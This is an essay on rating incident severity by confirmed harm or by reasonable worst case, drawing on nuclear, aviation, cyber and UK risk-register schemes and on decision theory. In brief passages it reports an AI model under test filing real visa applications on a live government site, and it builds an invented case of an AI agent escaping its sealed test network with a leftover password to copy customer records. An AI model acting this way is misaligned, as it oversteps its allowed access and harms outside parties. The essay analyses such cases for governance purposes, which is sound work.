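# Rating the severity of incidents by confirmed evidence or by reasonable worst case

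## What a severity level is for, and two ways to set one

A severity level marks how serious an event is on an ordered scale. Nuclear regulators rate accidents at power plants this way, cyber security agencies rate attacks on networks, and governments and companies are now working out how to rate failures of AI systems. Whoever sets the level usually has to do so before all the facts are known. They can base it on the harm that investigators have already established or on the worst outcome that is still plausible. Relying on established harm tends to delay the rating, while relying on the worst plausible outcome tends to make it too high.

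Under a confirmed-evidence rule, officials set the level by harm or releases (of radioactive material or stolen data, for example) that they have already established. Under a worst-case rule, they set it by the worst outcome they still judge plausible. Officials must still decide how much proof is enough to establish a harm under the first rule, and how unlikely an outcome must be before they may ignore it under the second. Two authorities that both follow a worst-case rule can rate the same incident several levels apart if one ignores outcomes less likely than one in ten and the other ignores only those less likely than one in a thousand.

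AI developers have recently had events of this kind to rate. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, after failing to load a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts the episode and adds that the department processed none of them. There is no shared scale for rating how serious this was. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, surveyed the field and found no standardised classification for AI incidents. In the later *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to establish their own severity scoring and list incident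 severity scores among the areas for future work.

### What officials use a level for

One use of a severity level is to inform the public. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990, exists for this purpose. It has seven levels, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains in *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* that each step up means an event about ten times as severe. A newspaper reader with no knowledge of reactors can tell from the level whether an event was a fault or a disaster. The agency is firm that the level should only inform the public. In *The INES Scale* it writes that INES "is not an emergency classification system", because emergency decisions depend on things the rating method leaves out, such as the weather, the number of people nearby and how they could be evacuated.

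Other scales exist to trigger a response. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts cyber attacks into six categories and lists who typically responds to each and what they do. US federal agencies share a cyber severity schema with a similar purpose. According to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, it gives departments a common view of how urgent an incident is, how senior the people coordinating the response need to be, and how much to invest in it.

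The remaining use is to keep a comparable record, so that people can later count events and look for trends. In the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, for example, a language model reads the reports of each incident in a public database and assigns one of five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm. "Negligible" also covers incidents for which nobody reported harm of that type, so the record does not distinguish between no harm and unreported harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical study of such records, points out that severity labels put incidents in order but do not justify treating the gaps between levels as equal. Two incidents at level 3 therefore need not add up to one at level 2 and one at level 4, and an average severity may mean very little.

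These uses conflict, mostly over timing. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff at a US nuclear plant have 15 minutes from the first indications of an event to classify it and declare an emergency, and another 15 to notify the state and county. Nobody can establish the final harm in 15 minutes. People who keep a record of incidents can wait a year for the investigation, and probably should. The public wants an early rating that will still be true next month, which is the hardest of these demands to meet.

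### Rating an event and planning for a risk

INES rates events that have happened, whereas the UK government's "reasonable worst case" is a planning assumption that officials write down beforehand. It describes the worst plausible form of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. The two are therefore different kinds of thing, though they are usually contrasted as the models for going by the evidence and assuming the worst.

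The pandemic entry in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* shows the difference. Planners assume a disease that makes up to half the population ill, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives this scenario the top impact score, "catastrophic", and a likelihood of 5 to 25% over five years. The scenario is hypothetical and is meant to give hospitals and firms something definite to prepare for. The UK government warns in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) that such scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". An event rating normally has one number, but the register rates impact and likelihood separately. Readers can therefore see that the pandemic would be catastrophic and that it will probably not come in the next five years. When officials rate a live event by its worst outcome and publish a single level, readers cannot see how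 likely that outcome is.

People can also make the opposite mistake and use a scale for events to plan for risks. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, criticises the US cyber schema because it assesses consequences after an event, so planners cannot use it to estimate risks or set priorities. In AI, the wording of the levels does little to distinguish the two tasks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that asked 272 experts to judge AI risks in advance, used a five-step scale whose top step begins above one million deaths. That scale and the MIT tracker's are both derived from a harm taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Readers therefore need context to know whether "catastrophic" describes a recorded incident or one that an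 expert fears.

INES is also a poor example of a pure confirmed-evidence rule. The IAEA says raters consider consequences that happened "or could have happened", so they can rate a safety equipment failure that hurt nobody. They are judging in hindsight a danger that has passed, which differs from judging during an event what may still happen.

The comparison is still useful because officials in both cases must decide what to assume while facts are missing. A planner with no pandemic to observe assumes that half the population will fall ill. An official with an actual event but only a fraction of the data must also assume something about the rest. Under the confirmed-evidence rule, officials in practice assume that the unknown harm is zero, which is as much a guess as assuming the worst credible case.

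### Four quantities in one invented case

Much of the confusion about severity comes from using one word for four different quantities. A made-up case can separate them. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools with little supervision, inside a sealed-off copy of a network. On a Friday an engineer notices that the agent has used a leftover password to get into another company's servers. The logs show that it copied 200 customer records, but several days of logs are missing. Suppose also that level 1 on the severity scale means fewer than 1,000 copied records, level 2 starts at 1,000, and each further level starts at ten times the one before, so level 5 starts at one million.

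The harm known so far is 200 records, which is level 1.

The harm that has occurred but is not yet known is whatever the agent did during the gap. Suppose it had actually copied 4,000 records by that Friday, 3,800 more than the count shows, though nobody in the story could know this on the day. Real developers have been in this position. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after a badly contained OpenAI security test in the summer of 2026 alarmed the field, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. Sometimes better logs would not help. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers in the trained model), where the developer may observe the theft but cannot see the harm that follows elsewhere.

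Expected final harm is a forecast, and it includes damage still to come. The agent may have left a script running, and the password may open other machines. The developer's team puts a 60% chance on the total staying at 200 records, 30% on its reaching 5,000, 9% on 100,000 and 1% on 5 million. The expected total weights each outcome by its probability:

0.60 × 200 + 0.30 × 5,000 + 0.09 × 100,000 + 0.01 × 5,000,000 = 60,620 records.

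That is level 3, although none of the four outcomes the team considered falls in level 3.

The reasonable worst case is the worst outcome left after the team sets aside highly unlikely ones. If a 1% chance counts as highly unlikely, the reasonable worst case is 100,000 records, or level 4.

| Quantity | Records | Level | What it depends on that Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm known so far | 200 | 1 | The logs in hand |
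| Harm that has occurred but is not yet known | 3,800 (4,000 with the known part) | 2 for the total | Facts that only a later investigation can recover |
| Expected final harm | 60,620 | 3 | The team's probabilities |
| Reasonable worst case | 100,000 | 4 | Where the team draws the line of plausibility |

Expected harm can exceed the reasonable worst case. More than four-fifths of the expected total in this example comes from the 1% outcome, which the reasonable worst case leaves out. If that outcome had been 10 million records, the expected total would have been 110,620, more than the reasonable worst case. For risks with a long tail of rare disasters, an official who plans for the reasonable worst case may be assuming less harm than the average.

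### Lag and inflation

By the time engineers cancel the password on Saturday, a leftover script has copied another 1,000 records. The final total is 5,000, which is level 2. Investigators recover the missing logs the following Friday and can then prove that total.

Classification lag is the time between an event reaching a given severity and officials rating it at that level. If the agent copied its thousandth record on the Tuesday, three days before anyone noticed, the event reached level 2 that day, but under the confirmed-evidence rule it was not rated level 2 until ten days later. No rule could have shortened the first three days, because nobody knew there was anything to rate. The other seven passed while the team waited for proof. In real cases, such as the visa applications of May and August that were disclosed in October, the delay can include slow detection, confirmation and publication,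 and a different rating rule would shorten only the wait for confirmation. If the harm happens where the developer can't see it, proof may never arrive, and under the confirmed-evidence rule the event would then never be rated at the level it reached.

Severity inflation is a pattern, across many events, of ratings higher than the harm that follows, so that high levels lose their meaning. A single rating that turns out too high is not inflation, and level 4 was a fair description of what the team could not rule out on that Friday. If there were a hundred such Fridays and the team's probabilities were exactly right, the worst-case rule would give level 4 every time, but about ninety of the events would end lower, nine would end at level 4, and one would end higher. The confirmed-evidence rule would give level 1 every time, which would be right in about sixty cases and too low in forty. The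 worst-case rule therefore overstates most events even when everyone applying it is honest and well calibrated, and the confirmed-evidence rule is right more often. Whether it is the better rule depends on how much harm a late rating does compared with a high one, which a count of correct ratings does not measure.

Revision can undo some of the damage. When details are missing early on, countries may issue a provisional INES rating, and the IAEA expects a final rating later with any differences explained. This corrects the record more reliably than it changes people's first impression. In comments to the NRC on INES, US industry representatives worried that an overly conservative rating of a minor fuel fault could reduce public confidence, and they urged particular caution about provisional ratings. They had an obvious interest in low ratings, but the effect they described is believable.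 Gomez and colleagues reach a related conclusion about responders. Some AI harms are continuous and worldwide, so a trigger that counts them is always on, which makes escalation meaningless.

### Between the two rules, and both at once

The two rules are the ends of a range. An official can also rate by the most likely outcome, by expected harm, or by any outcome with, say, a one-in-five chance. The US cyber schema falls somewhere between the two rules. In SecurityWeek's summary, level zero is for an "unsubstantiated or inconsequential event", level two for an incident that "may" affect public health or national security, and level three for one that is "likely" to have a demonstrable effect on them. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* reserve the top level for an "imminent threat" to, for example, wide-scale critical infrastructure or American lives. An incident can therefore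 rise from level two to level three because the evidence is stronger, even if the feared harm is much the same. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to alert immediately, but it makes the level harder to interpret afterwards, since a level three could be a modest harm that was nearly certain or a larger one that was less likely.

An authority can also keep two ratings, and a serious event at an American reactor can receive both. Plant staff set the rating that guides the response. They choose one of the four classes in the NRC's *Emergency Classification*, from "Notification of Unusual Event" to "General Emergency", based on the event's "potential or actual" effects. The INES rating is for the public. The NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* says that operators need not use INES to classify events or to alert anyone off site. The NRC sends the IAEA a rating for events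 at level 2 or above and for those that attract international interest. The IAEA wants the separation to apply in both directions, and says that the scale of an emergency response should not automatically decide the INES rating.

Gomez and colleagues tried something similar on AI incidents. One of their ten test cases was a platform for AI agents that had left a database exposed. They rated the harm that resulted at 2 to 3 on a five-step severity scale, and the harm that could have followed if someone had exploited the exposed database at 4 to 5. Their framework has a separate criterion for near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and it produced an "alert" without anyone having to record a level 5 harm that never happened. In the invented Friday example, the developer could likewise announce a provisional level 1 and disclose that several days of logs are missing,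 while running the response at level 4. Outsiders who learned of both numbers might well suspect a cover-up, so the developer would do better to publish the reason for the difference along with the lower number.

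## What the written rules require

Few written schemes follow either rule strictly. Most let raters count both what happened and what could have happened, but limit how much the potential harm can raise the level. Under the IAEA's *INES* user's manual (2009), potential harm alone can take an event no higher than level 3.

### How INES counts actual harm

Raters work out a separate level for an event's impact on people and the environment, on the radiological barriers and controls inside the facility, and on "defence in depth", the nuclear industry's term for using several safeguards so that one failure does not cause an accident. The highest of the three levels becomes the rating, so an event that scores nothing in two areas and 5 in the third is a level 5.

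The IAEA calls levels 1 to 3 incidents and levels 4 to 7 accidents. The tenfold steps between levels were designed with Chernobyl in mind as the top of the scale, so that lesser accidents would rank clearly below it. Three Mile Island, the 1979 core melt in Pennsylvania, is a level 5. An event in which radiation kills one person is a level 4.

For large releases, raters go by how much radioactive material escaped and ignore the doses people received. If the authorities evacuate a town in time, the doses may be tiny even if the accident was severe, and a rating by dose would then make it look minor.

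Raters express the size of a release in terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131. A terabecquerel is an activity of a million million radioactive decays per second. A damaged reactor releases many substances, and the same activity of each can give people very different doses. Raters therefore multiply the activity of each substance by a conversion factor and add up the results. The factor is 1 for iodine-131, 20 for strontium-90, 40 for caesium-137 and 10,000 for plutonium-239. Noble gases count as zero. The IAEA admits that the choice of iodine was "somewhat arbitrary", since any of the important substances in a reactor release would have served.

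| Level | Release to the atmosphere, in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent | Suggested boundaries | Protective action the IAEA expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tens to hundreds | Up to about 500 | Probably none beyond local food controls |
| 5 | Hundreds to thousands | About 500 to 5,000 | Probably some, such as local sheltering or evacuation |
| 6 | Thousands to tens of thousands | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Very likely sheltering and evacuation |
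| 7 | More than several tens of thousands | Above about 50,000 | Very likely sheltering and evacuation, with health effects over a wide area |

The formal definitions are deliberately vague. Early estimates of a release can only be approximate, so the IAEA considers precise figures inappropriate in a definition. It puts the numerical boundaries in a footnote to help countries rate consistently.

The manual's worked examples come from real accidents. The IAEA does not name them, but several are easy to recognise. In one that resembles the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, a burning reactor released between 500 and 700 TBq of iodine-131 and between 20 and 40 TBq of caesium-137. The low and high totals are:

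500 + (40 × 20) = 1,300 TBq

700 + (40 × 40) = 2,300 TBq

Both estimates are level 5, so the rating is the same even though the high estimate is nearly twice the low one. Wide bands help a lot when the data are poor, at least for events that are not near a boundary.

The example that matches Chernobyl comes to 5.4 million TBq, more than a hundred times the threshold for level 7. If the scale continued in tenfold steps, it would be a level 9. Because the scale stops at 7, a level 7 rating doesn't show how far an accident exceeded the threshold.

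For smaller events, raters use the dose and the number of people exposed. Dose is usually measured in millisieverts (mSv), and most people receive two or three a year from natural sources. An event is at least a level 2 if one member of the public receives more than 10 mSv, at least a level 3 if ten or more people do, and at least a level 4 if a hundred or more do. The rule is stricter when radiation directly injures or kills people. The level then rises by one if more than three people are injured or killed, and by two if more than about 30 are.

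Another example closely resembles the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where people looking for scrap metal broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. Four people died. The amount of material released was far below the threshold for level 4, but one death would have made the accident a level 4, and four made it a level 5. Under the highest-result rule, the small release did not lower the rating.

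The IAEA also counts damage inside a plant as an "actual consequence", which stretches the usual meaning of the phrase. If more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts, the event is a level 5 even if the containment building holds everything in. In the example based on Three Mile Island, more than a tenth of the fuel melted, but the largest dose that anyone off site could have received was 0.8 mSv. Judged only by its release or doses, the accident would have rated far below level 4. Without a separate test for damaged barriers, raters would have had to call a core melt a level 3, which the IAEA thought too low for an event in which only the containment still separated a molten core from the public. The evidence for such a level 5 is solid, but it mostly shows how dangerous the situation was. Only level 7 requires a release to the environment, since dozens of radiation deaths could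 in principle justify a level 6 without one.

### Potential harm, up to level 3

On the IAEA's scale, raters can assign levels 1 to 3 for weakened safeguards alone, even if nobody was hurt and nothing was released. The IAEA allows this because most events the scale covers are failures of equipment or procedure with no actual consequences, and a scale of actual harm would put them all at zero.

To rate a failed safeguard, officials start with the maximum potential consequences, meaning the level the event would have reached if every safeguard had failed. If that level is 5 or higher, as at a power reactor, the rating for weakened safeguards can be at most 3. If it is 3 or 4, the rating can be at most 2, and if it is 2, the rating can be at most 1. Officials then consider how many safeguards were left and how good they were. They can add a level for wider problems, such as a single cause that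 disabled several safeguards, poor procedures, or a weak safety culture.

The worst case in this calculation depends mostly on the equipment. For a radioactive source, the IAEA states that the maximum potential consequences depend only on the strength of the source, not on the details of the event. Raters consider those details at the next stage, when they count the remaining safeguards. For a reactor running at power, they also consider how likely the plant was to need the safeguard that failed. For example, a broken pump matters less if plants need it only once in a thousand years.

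If somebody loses a radioactive source from the most dangerous category and a search of the likely places fails, the event is rated level 3. The IAEA tells raters to review the rating once the source is found. If the source was intact and inside a controlled area all along, the rating drops to level 1. If people handled it, the rating can rise, because raters then also count the doses those people received.

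The ceiling strongly limits worst-case thinking. The worst accident at a large reactor is a level 7, but a failure that leaves the plant with no safeguards in reserve is at most a level 3. The scale aims to make each level ten times as severe as the one below. Taken literally, this would make the failure ten thousand times less severe than the worst accident, which is hard to defend when the plant was one further failure away from disaster. However, the IAEA justifies the ceiling only by arguing that an increased likelihood of an accident should rank below an actual accident, not by calculation.

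### Ratings before the facts are in

The IAEA wants ratings early because the media and the public will otherwise speculate. Participation is voluntary, but it encourages countries to tell each other about the more serious events within 24 hours if they can. The size of a release or the state of the fuel may still be unknown then, so a provisional rating can be based on a rough estimate. Because nobody can look inside an overheated reactor, the IAEA suggests that operators and regulators agree in advance on symptoms that indicate how much fuel has failed, such as the radioactivity of the cooling water.

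The manual also addresses the hardest case, a serious release that has not happened but will unless someone regains control. The provisional level is then likely to reflect "what has actually occurred so far". Raters still apply all the criteria, so they can count damaged fuel and lost safeguards, but not the release that has yet to happen. A reactor that has lost all cooling but still has intact fuel is therefore rated level 3 at most. Hours later it may be rated level 5 because the fuel has melted, and after that perhaps 6 or 7. Japanese regulators were using this guidance when the Fukushima accident began in 2011.

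INES is much less strict about harm that may already have happened without anyone knowing. If a package turns out to have had poor shielding and nobody can say who was exposed, raters reconstruct the likely course of events and estimate the probable doses. They do the same when a lost source has been found, preferring realistic assumptions to worst-case ones. They may count doses that people could easily have received, but according to a footnote they should not invent a scenario different from the one that occurred.

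Under this approach, raters make a best estimate of the unknown part of past harm and ignore future harm. In the invented case of the AI agent that copied customer records, a rater would estimate what the agent had probably taken during the days of missing logs, but not what it might still take. This rule is more sensible than counting only the 200 proven records, but the rater would still have missed the script that was left running.

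### How the UK chooses and scores a worst case

UK officials write the National Risk Register without an actual event to assess, so they have to construct one. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the government department or agency responsible for each risk draws up its reasonable worst case with experts and data from many sources. Panels from industry, charities and academia then challenge the scenario and its scores. A risk gets several scenarios if it could unfold in ways that need quite different plans. Flooding, for example, has separate scenarios for coasts, rivers and surface water.

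The published method gives no percentage below which a variation of a risk is too unlikely to include, so the most important cutoff in the exercise depends on the judgement of the department and its critics. A scenario can be "reasonable" without being fairly likely. Officials leave out the extreme versions of a risk but keep risks that are themselves very rare. The lowest band on the likelihood scale is for scenarios with less than a 0.2% chance of happening in the period.

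They score likelihood from 1 to 5. Each band reaches about five times as high as the one below it.

| Score | Chance that the scenario happens at least once in the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% |
| 3 | 1 to 5% |
| 4 | 5 to 25% |
| 5 | More than 25% |

The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate acts, because malicious threats change faster. This makes scores harder to compare, since an attack and an accident that both score 3 have the same chance of happening within their own periods, but the attack is roughly two and a half times as likely in any one year. For attacks, officials estimate the percentage by weighing the attackers' intentions against their capabilities and the vulnerability of their targets, which is less firm evidence than a record of past floods.

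Impact also runs from 1 to 5, on a logarithmic scale from "minor" to "catastrophic". Officials first score each of seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5: harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international relations, and public behaviour, including outrage. In 2023 the Cabinet Office described the overall score as a combination of the seven. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government says the most severe consequences among the seven drive impact, which sounds closer to the INES practice of taking the highest result.

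Both scores also have a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis, and outside events that might change the assessment. Lines from each risk's dot on the published chart show this uncertainty. None of the schemes for live events described below publishes a similar indication of uncertainty alongside its ratings, although their raters usually know less.

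### AI in the UK registers

The recent UK registers include AI, but without a worst-case scenario of its own. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) lists it among the chronic risks, which are long-running pressures such as climate change rather than sudden emergencies. A companion document, the government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 such risks.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government keeps all risks under review, but he did not commit to including these scenarios. He pointed to the treatment of AI as a chronic risk and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

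The new edition came out on 14 July 2026, with 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The government's guide to it names no standalone AI risk, but several of the additions cover related risks. One is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. Two others cover data infrastructure, one for a cyber attack and one for other disruption. The guide still lists AI as a chronic risk and says it can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. Departments must also show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the emergencies they assess.

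Officials assess chronic risks, including AI, by a separate method and do not place them on the five-point impact scale for emergencies. The UK therefore has an agreed figure for how bad a reasonable worst-case pandemic would be, but these documents contain none for AI. An official who wanted to rate an AI incident by its reasonable worst case would have to write the scenario when the incident happened.

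The 2026 edition also shows that a level can change without an incident. Officials raised the impact score for a water supply failure to 5, the highest, because further analysis pointed to much larger effects on essential services than they had expected.

### Nuclear emergency classes

Staff at American nuclear plants classify an emergency by comparing readings with emergency action levels, which are thresholds set in advance, each tied to one of the four emergency classes. People argue months or years beforehand about what is plausible, so staff do not have to write scenarios during an incident. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50*, the thresholds must draw on instruments and conditions inside the plant, such as pressure in the containment building and the response of the emergency cooling system, as well as on radiation monitoring. The operator agrees the first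 set with state and local authorities, the NRC approves them, and the operator reviews them with those authorities every year.

Operators have 15 minutes to classify and declare an emergency, starting when they have indications that the plant has passed a threshold, even if they do not know why. Once they have identified the right class, they must declare the emergency as soon as possible, even if only five minutes have gone by. They may not treat the 15 minutes as a grace period in which to repair the plant and avoid a declaration, which any organisation that rates its own emergencies is tempted to do.

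The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, a draft revision of industry guidance, defines the classes. An Unusual Event requires only a potential loss of safety at the plant. An Alert requires an actual or potential substantial loss. A Site Area Emergency requires actual or likely major failures of functions that protect the public. In a General Emergency, serious core damage has happened or is imminent, the containment might fail, and staff can reasonably expect doses beyond the site high enough to call for protecting the public.

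Higher classes cover worse possible events and require staff to have stronger grounds for expecting them. The wording moves from "potential" to "likely" to "imminent", much as it does in CISA's levels for cyber incidents. Plant staff can declare the top class before any radiation has escaped, but a remote possibility of disaster is not enough.

The reactor that has lost all its cooling with its fuel intact is at most a level 3 on INES. Under the US scheme, the plant is in a General Emergency, the highest class, if melting is imminent and the containment may not hold. Both ratings are correct, because the county needs to know whether to get its buses ready, while the INES rating is for people who want to know what has happened. The two schemes also differ over sabotage. US plants must have thresholds for hostile action, whereas the IAEA does not intend INES for security events or for deliberate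 attempts to expose people to radiation.

Each class also has a set purpose. An Alert ensures that emergency staff are available in case things get worse. A Site Area Emergency opens the response centres and puts the people who would run an evacuation at their posts. A mistaken Alert therefore mainly takes up staff time, which is probably one reason plants can declare one on potential alone.

### Aviation

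European aviation authorities go furthest in disregarding actual harm. Since 2023 they have had to score reported safety occurrences, the great majority of which hurt nobody, on the European Risk Classification Scheme. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires the score to reflect the risk of an occurrence "and not its actual outcome". Analysts assess what the worst likely accident would have been and how close the occurrence came to it.

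Analysts begin with the most likely type of accident, such as a mid-air collision or an aircraft leaving the runway. They then estimate how many people could have died, based on the aircraft's size and how near it was to a populated area or a hazardous site such as a chemical plant. They record the estimate as a letter: X for more than 100 deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one, and E for injuries only. "Worst likely" is narrower than "worst plausible", since an analyst who thinks the aircraft would most likely have left the runway cannot choose a mid-air collision just because it would have been worse.

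Analysts score closeness to an accident using a list of eight weighted barriers. For example, good design and maintenance have a weight of 5, a working warning system has 3, and last-moment recovery has 1. Analysts identify the barrier that stopped the occurrence from becoming an accident and add its weight to the weights of the barriers that remained after it. They leave out earlier barriers, which had not prevented anything. They then convert the sum, which ranges from 0 to 18, to a score from 0 to 9, where 0 means that the accident happened.

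Suppose two airliners with more than 100 people aboard are on course to collide, a cockpit warning sounds, and the crews follow it. The warning system counts for 3. Last-moment recovery and the final category, "protections", which includes luck, add 1 each if they were still available. The sum of 5 converts to a score of 3, so the occurrence is rated X3. If the warning system had failed and one pilot had swerved after seeing the other aircraft, only the last two barriers would count. The sum would be 2 and the occurrence would be rated X1. Nobody was hurt in either version and the worst likely accident was the same, but the Commission's chart marks the first yellow, for elevated risk, and the second red, for high risk.

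Every combination also has a numerical value, so authorities can add occurrences together. An X3 is worth 1,000 and an X1 is worth 100,000. A near miss that could have killed more than 100 people, with a barrier score of 2, is worth 10,000, the same as an accident that killed one person. The Commission, unlike the designers of the other schemes, has specified how to weigh near misses against accidents, though people will disagree about whether it chose the right values.

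The method is weak where information is missing. Analysts may record whether they know or have assumed that a barrier held or failed, but a barrier that an analyst assumed was working lowers the score as much as one that an investigator checked. The regulation does not specify whether to assume a barrier held or failed when there is no evidence. Two careful analysts could therefore give the same incomplete report different colours, and the final code would not show which parts were assumed.

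Airlines and air traffic organisations often have their own scoring methods, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) includes a procedure for converting scores from two common ones. Under the regulation, the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency reviews the classification in each report, amends it if necessary and endorses it. The scheme's key purpose is to classify the risk of each occurrence in the same way across Europe, but the Commission also wants it to show when a high-risk occurrence calls for rapid action. Neither regulation sets a deadline for the score, which is a gap because a late score is little help in prompting rapid action.

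### Cyber incidents

The US National Cyber Incident Scoring System counts actual and potential harm together and has to work quickly. A civilian federal agency must report an incident to CISA within one hour after its security team identifies it, giving best estimates where the facts are incomplete. CISA sends back a risk rating within another hour.

CISA's analysts score eight attributes. Some describe what has happened, such as the effect on services so far and the kind of data lost. The options for data loss include one for a loss that the agency suspects but has not confirmed. Other attributes describe the attack, including who is behind it and how deep in the network they are. Depth is rated on a seven-level scale that ends at the systems that keep a site physically safe. Potential impact is a separate attribute. CISA judges it independently of the reporting agency, along with the type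 of attacker and how much other sectors depend on the victim.

CISA defines potential impact as the effect on the whole country if the victim's services stopped entirely. This assumes the worst case for the organisation, whatever the intruder is actually doing there. Someone reading email at a power company would in principle get the same potential impact score as someone inside its control systems, so only the other attributes could distinguish the two cases. The IAEA treats radioactive sources similarly, starting from what the source could do and then adjusting for the event.

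After that the methods part. The OSCE, a European security organisation that has compared national schemes, describes the American calculation as a weighted mean between 0 and 100:

score = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 8 × score 8)

The total determines the priority level. CISA scores potential impact separately but then averages it with the other attributes, so low scores elsewhere can offset a high potential impact. In a simplified version with two equally weighted attributes, an incident that scores 10 for harm so far and 90 for potential harm would total 50, the same as one that scores 50 for both. The first might be an intruder who has just got into a dam's controls, and the second an office that has lost a week's work. If CISA took the highest result, as INES raters do, the first would score 90.

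Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight the real system gives to potential impact. NCCIC, the government's former cyber incident centre, published a calculator called the *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, but its weights are notional and differ from the ones the centre used. Withholding the real weights may be sensible, since attackers could learn from them, but it means the victim of an attack cannot check its own rating.

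A separate decision, whether an incident is "major", has more serious consequences because agencies must report major incidents to Congress within seven days. The affected agency makes the final decision, even though it has the most to lose from the label. CISA suggests the label when an incident reaches its High level, which requires a likely effect on, for example, public health or national security.

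### How levels come down

In all these schemes, the rules for reaching a level are more detailed than the rules for lowering one, partly because a lower level means different things in different schemes. A nuclear emergency class describes the present state of a plant, so staff can lower it when the danger has passed. An INES rating describes an event and should come down only if the earlier estimate was wrong. Officials who gave a frightening event a high INES level could therefore lower it only by explaining that they had misjudged the event, even if the danger had passed. A rating for the response is much easier to set high because officials can lower it later without admitting a mistake.

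| Scheme | Evidence needed | Who decides | How fast | How a level comes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INES | For levels 4 to 7, a release, radiation doses or damage inside the plant; for levels 1 to 3, weakened safeguards are enough | The country concerned, through its national INES officer | Promptly; within 24 hours if possible for notice to other countries | A final rating replaces the provisional one, and officials explain any difference |
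| UK National Risk Register | No event; a worst plausible scenario built from data, modelling and expert judgement | The department that owns the risk, after challenge by experts | No deadline; the government updates the register at intervals | Officials reassess the risk for a later edition |
| US nuclear emergency classes | Indications that the plant has passed a threshold agreed in advance | The shift manager or emergency director at the plant | Within 15 minutes of the first indications | Staff downgrade or end the class under the plant's own procedures |
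| European aviation scheme | Enough detail to judge the worst likely accident and the remaining barriers, some of which analysts may assume | The national authority or the EU aviation safety agency | No deadline in the two regulations on the scheme | The authority amends the score when it reviews the report |
| US cyber incident scoring | The agency's best estimates, plus CISA's own view of the potential impact | CISA for the score; the affected agency for "major incident" | One hour to report and one hour to rate | No set procedure; agencies send updated information |

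## What decision theory says about waiting and assuming the worst

All of these schemes need a standard for how much evidence justifies a high level. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides one based on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Neither the confirmed-evidence rule nor the worst-case rule explicitly accounts for that harm.

### The basic threshold

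Suppose an official must either escalate an incident or wait. Escalating an event that turns out to be minor is a false alarm and costs C. Failing to escalate a severe event costs L, the harm that escalating would have prevented. If p is the probability that the event is severe, escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

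p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a missed severe event is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. The official should escalate an event with a 3% chance of being severe, even though it will almost certainly turn out to be minor.

The same formula appears in other fields. Liang (2026) derives it for statistical tests in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the threshold for treating a patient who may be ill as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above. Weather forecasters use C/L instead, because their users pay for a precaution whether or not the storm arrives. In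 an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so people should act when the forecast probability exceeds 10%. The two formulas give nearly the same threshold when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad each error would have to be, relative to the other, to justify a given cutoff. An authority that waits until it is 95% sure is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed severe event. One that escalates whenever a severe outcome has at least a 1% chance is acting as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would defend the first ratio for a serious accident. The second is easier to defend, but it is unlikely to be right for every kind of incident.

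L should include only the harm that escalating can prevent. If escalating would prevent half of the 50, L is 25 and the threshold rises to about 4%. Djulbegovic and colleagues make similar adjustments for how well a treatment works and how much a patient minds its harms. They also report that doctors have not widely used the original model, because its thresholds looked implausibly different from the ones doctors apply. Officials may also find a 2% threshold implausible.

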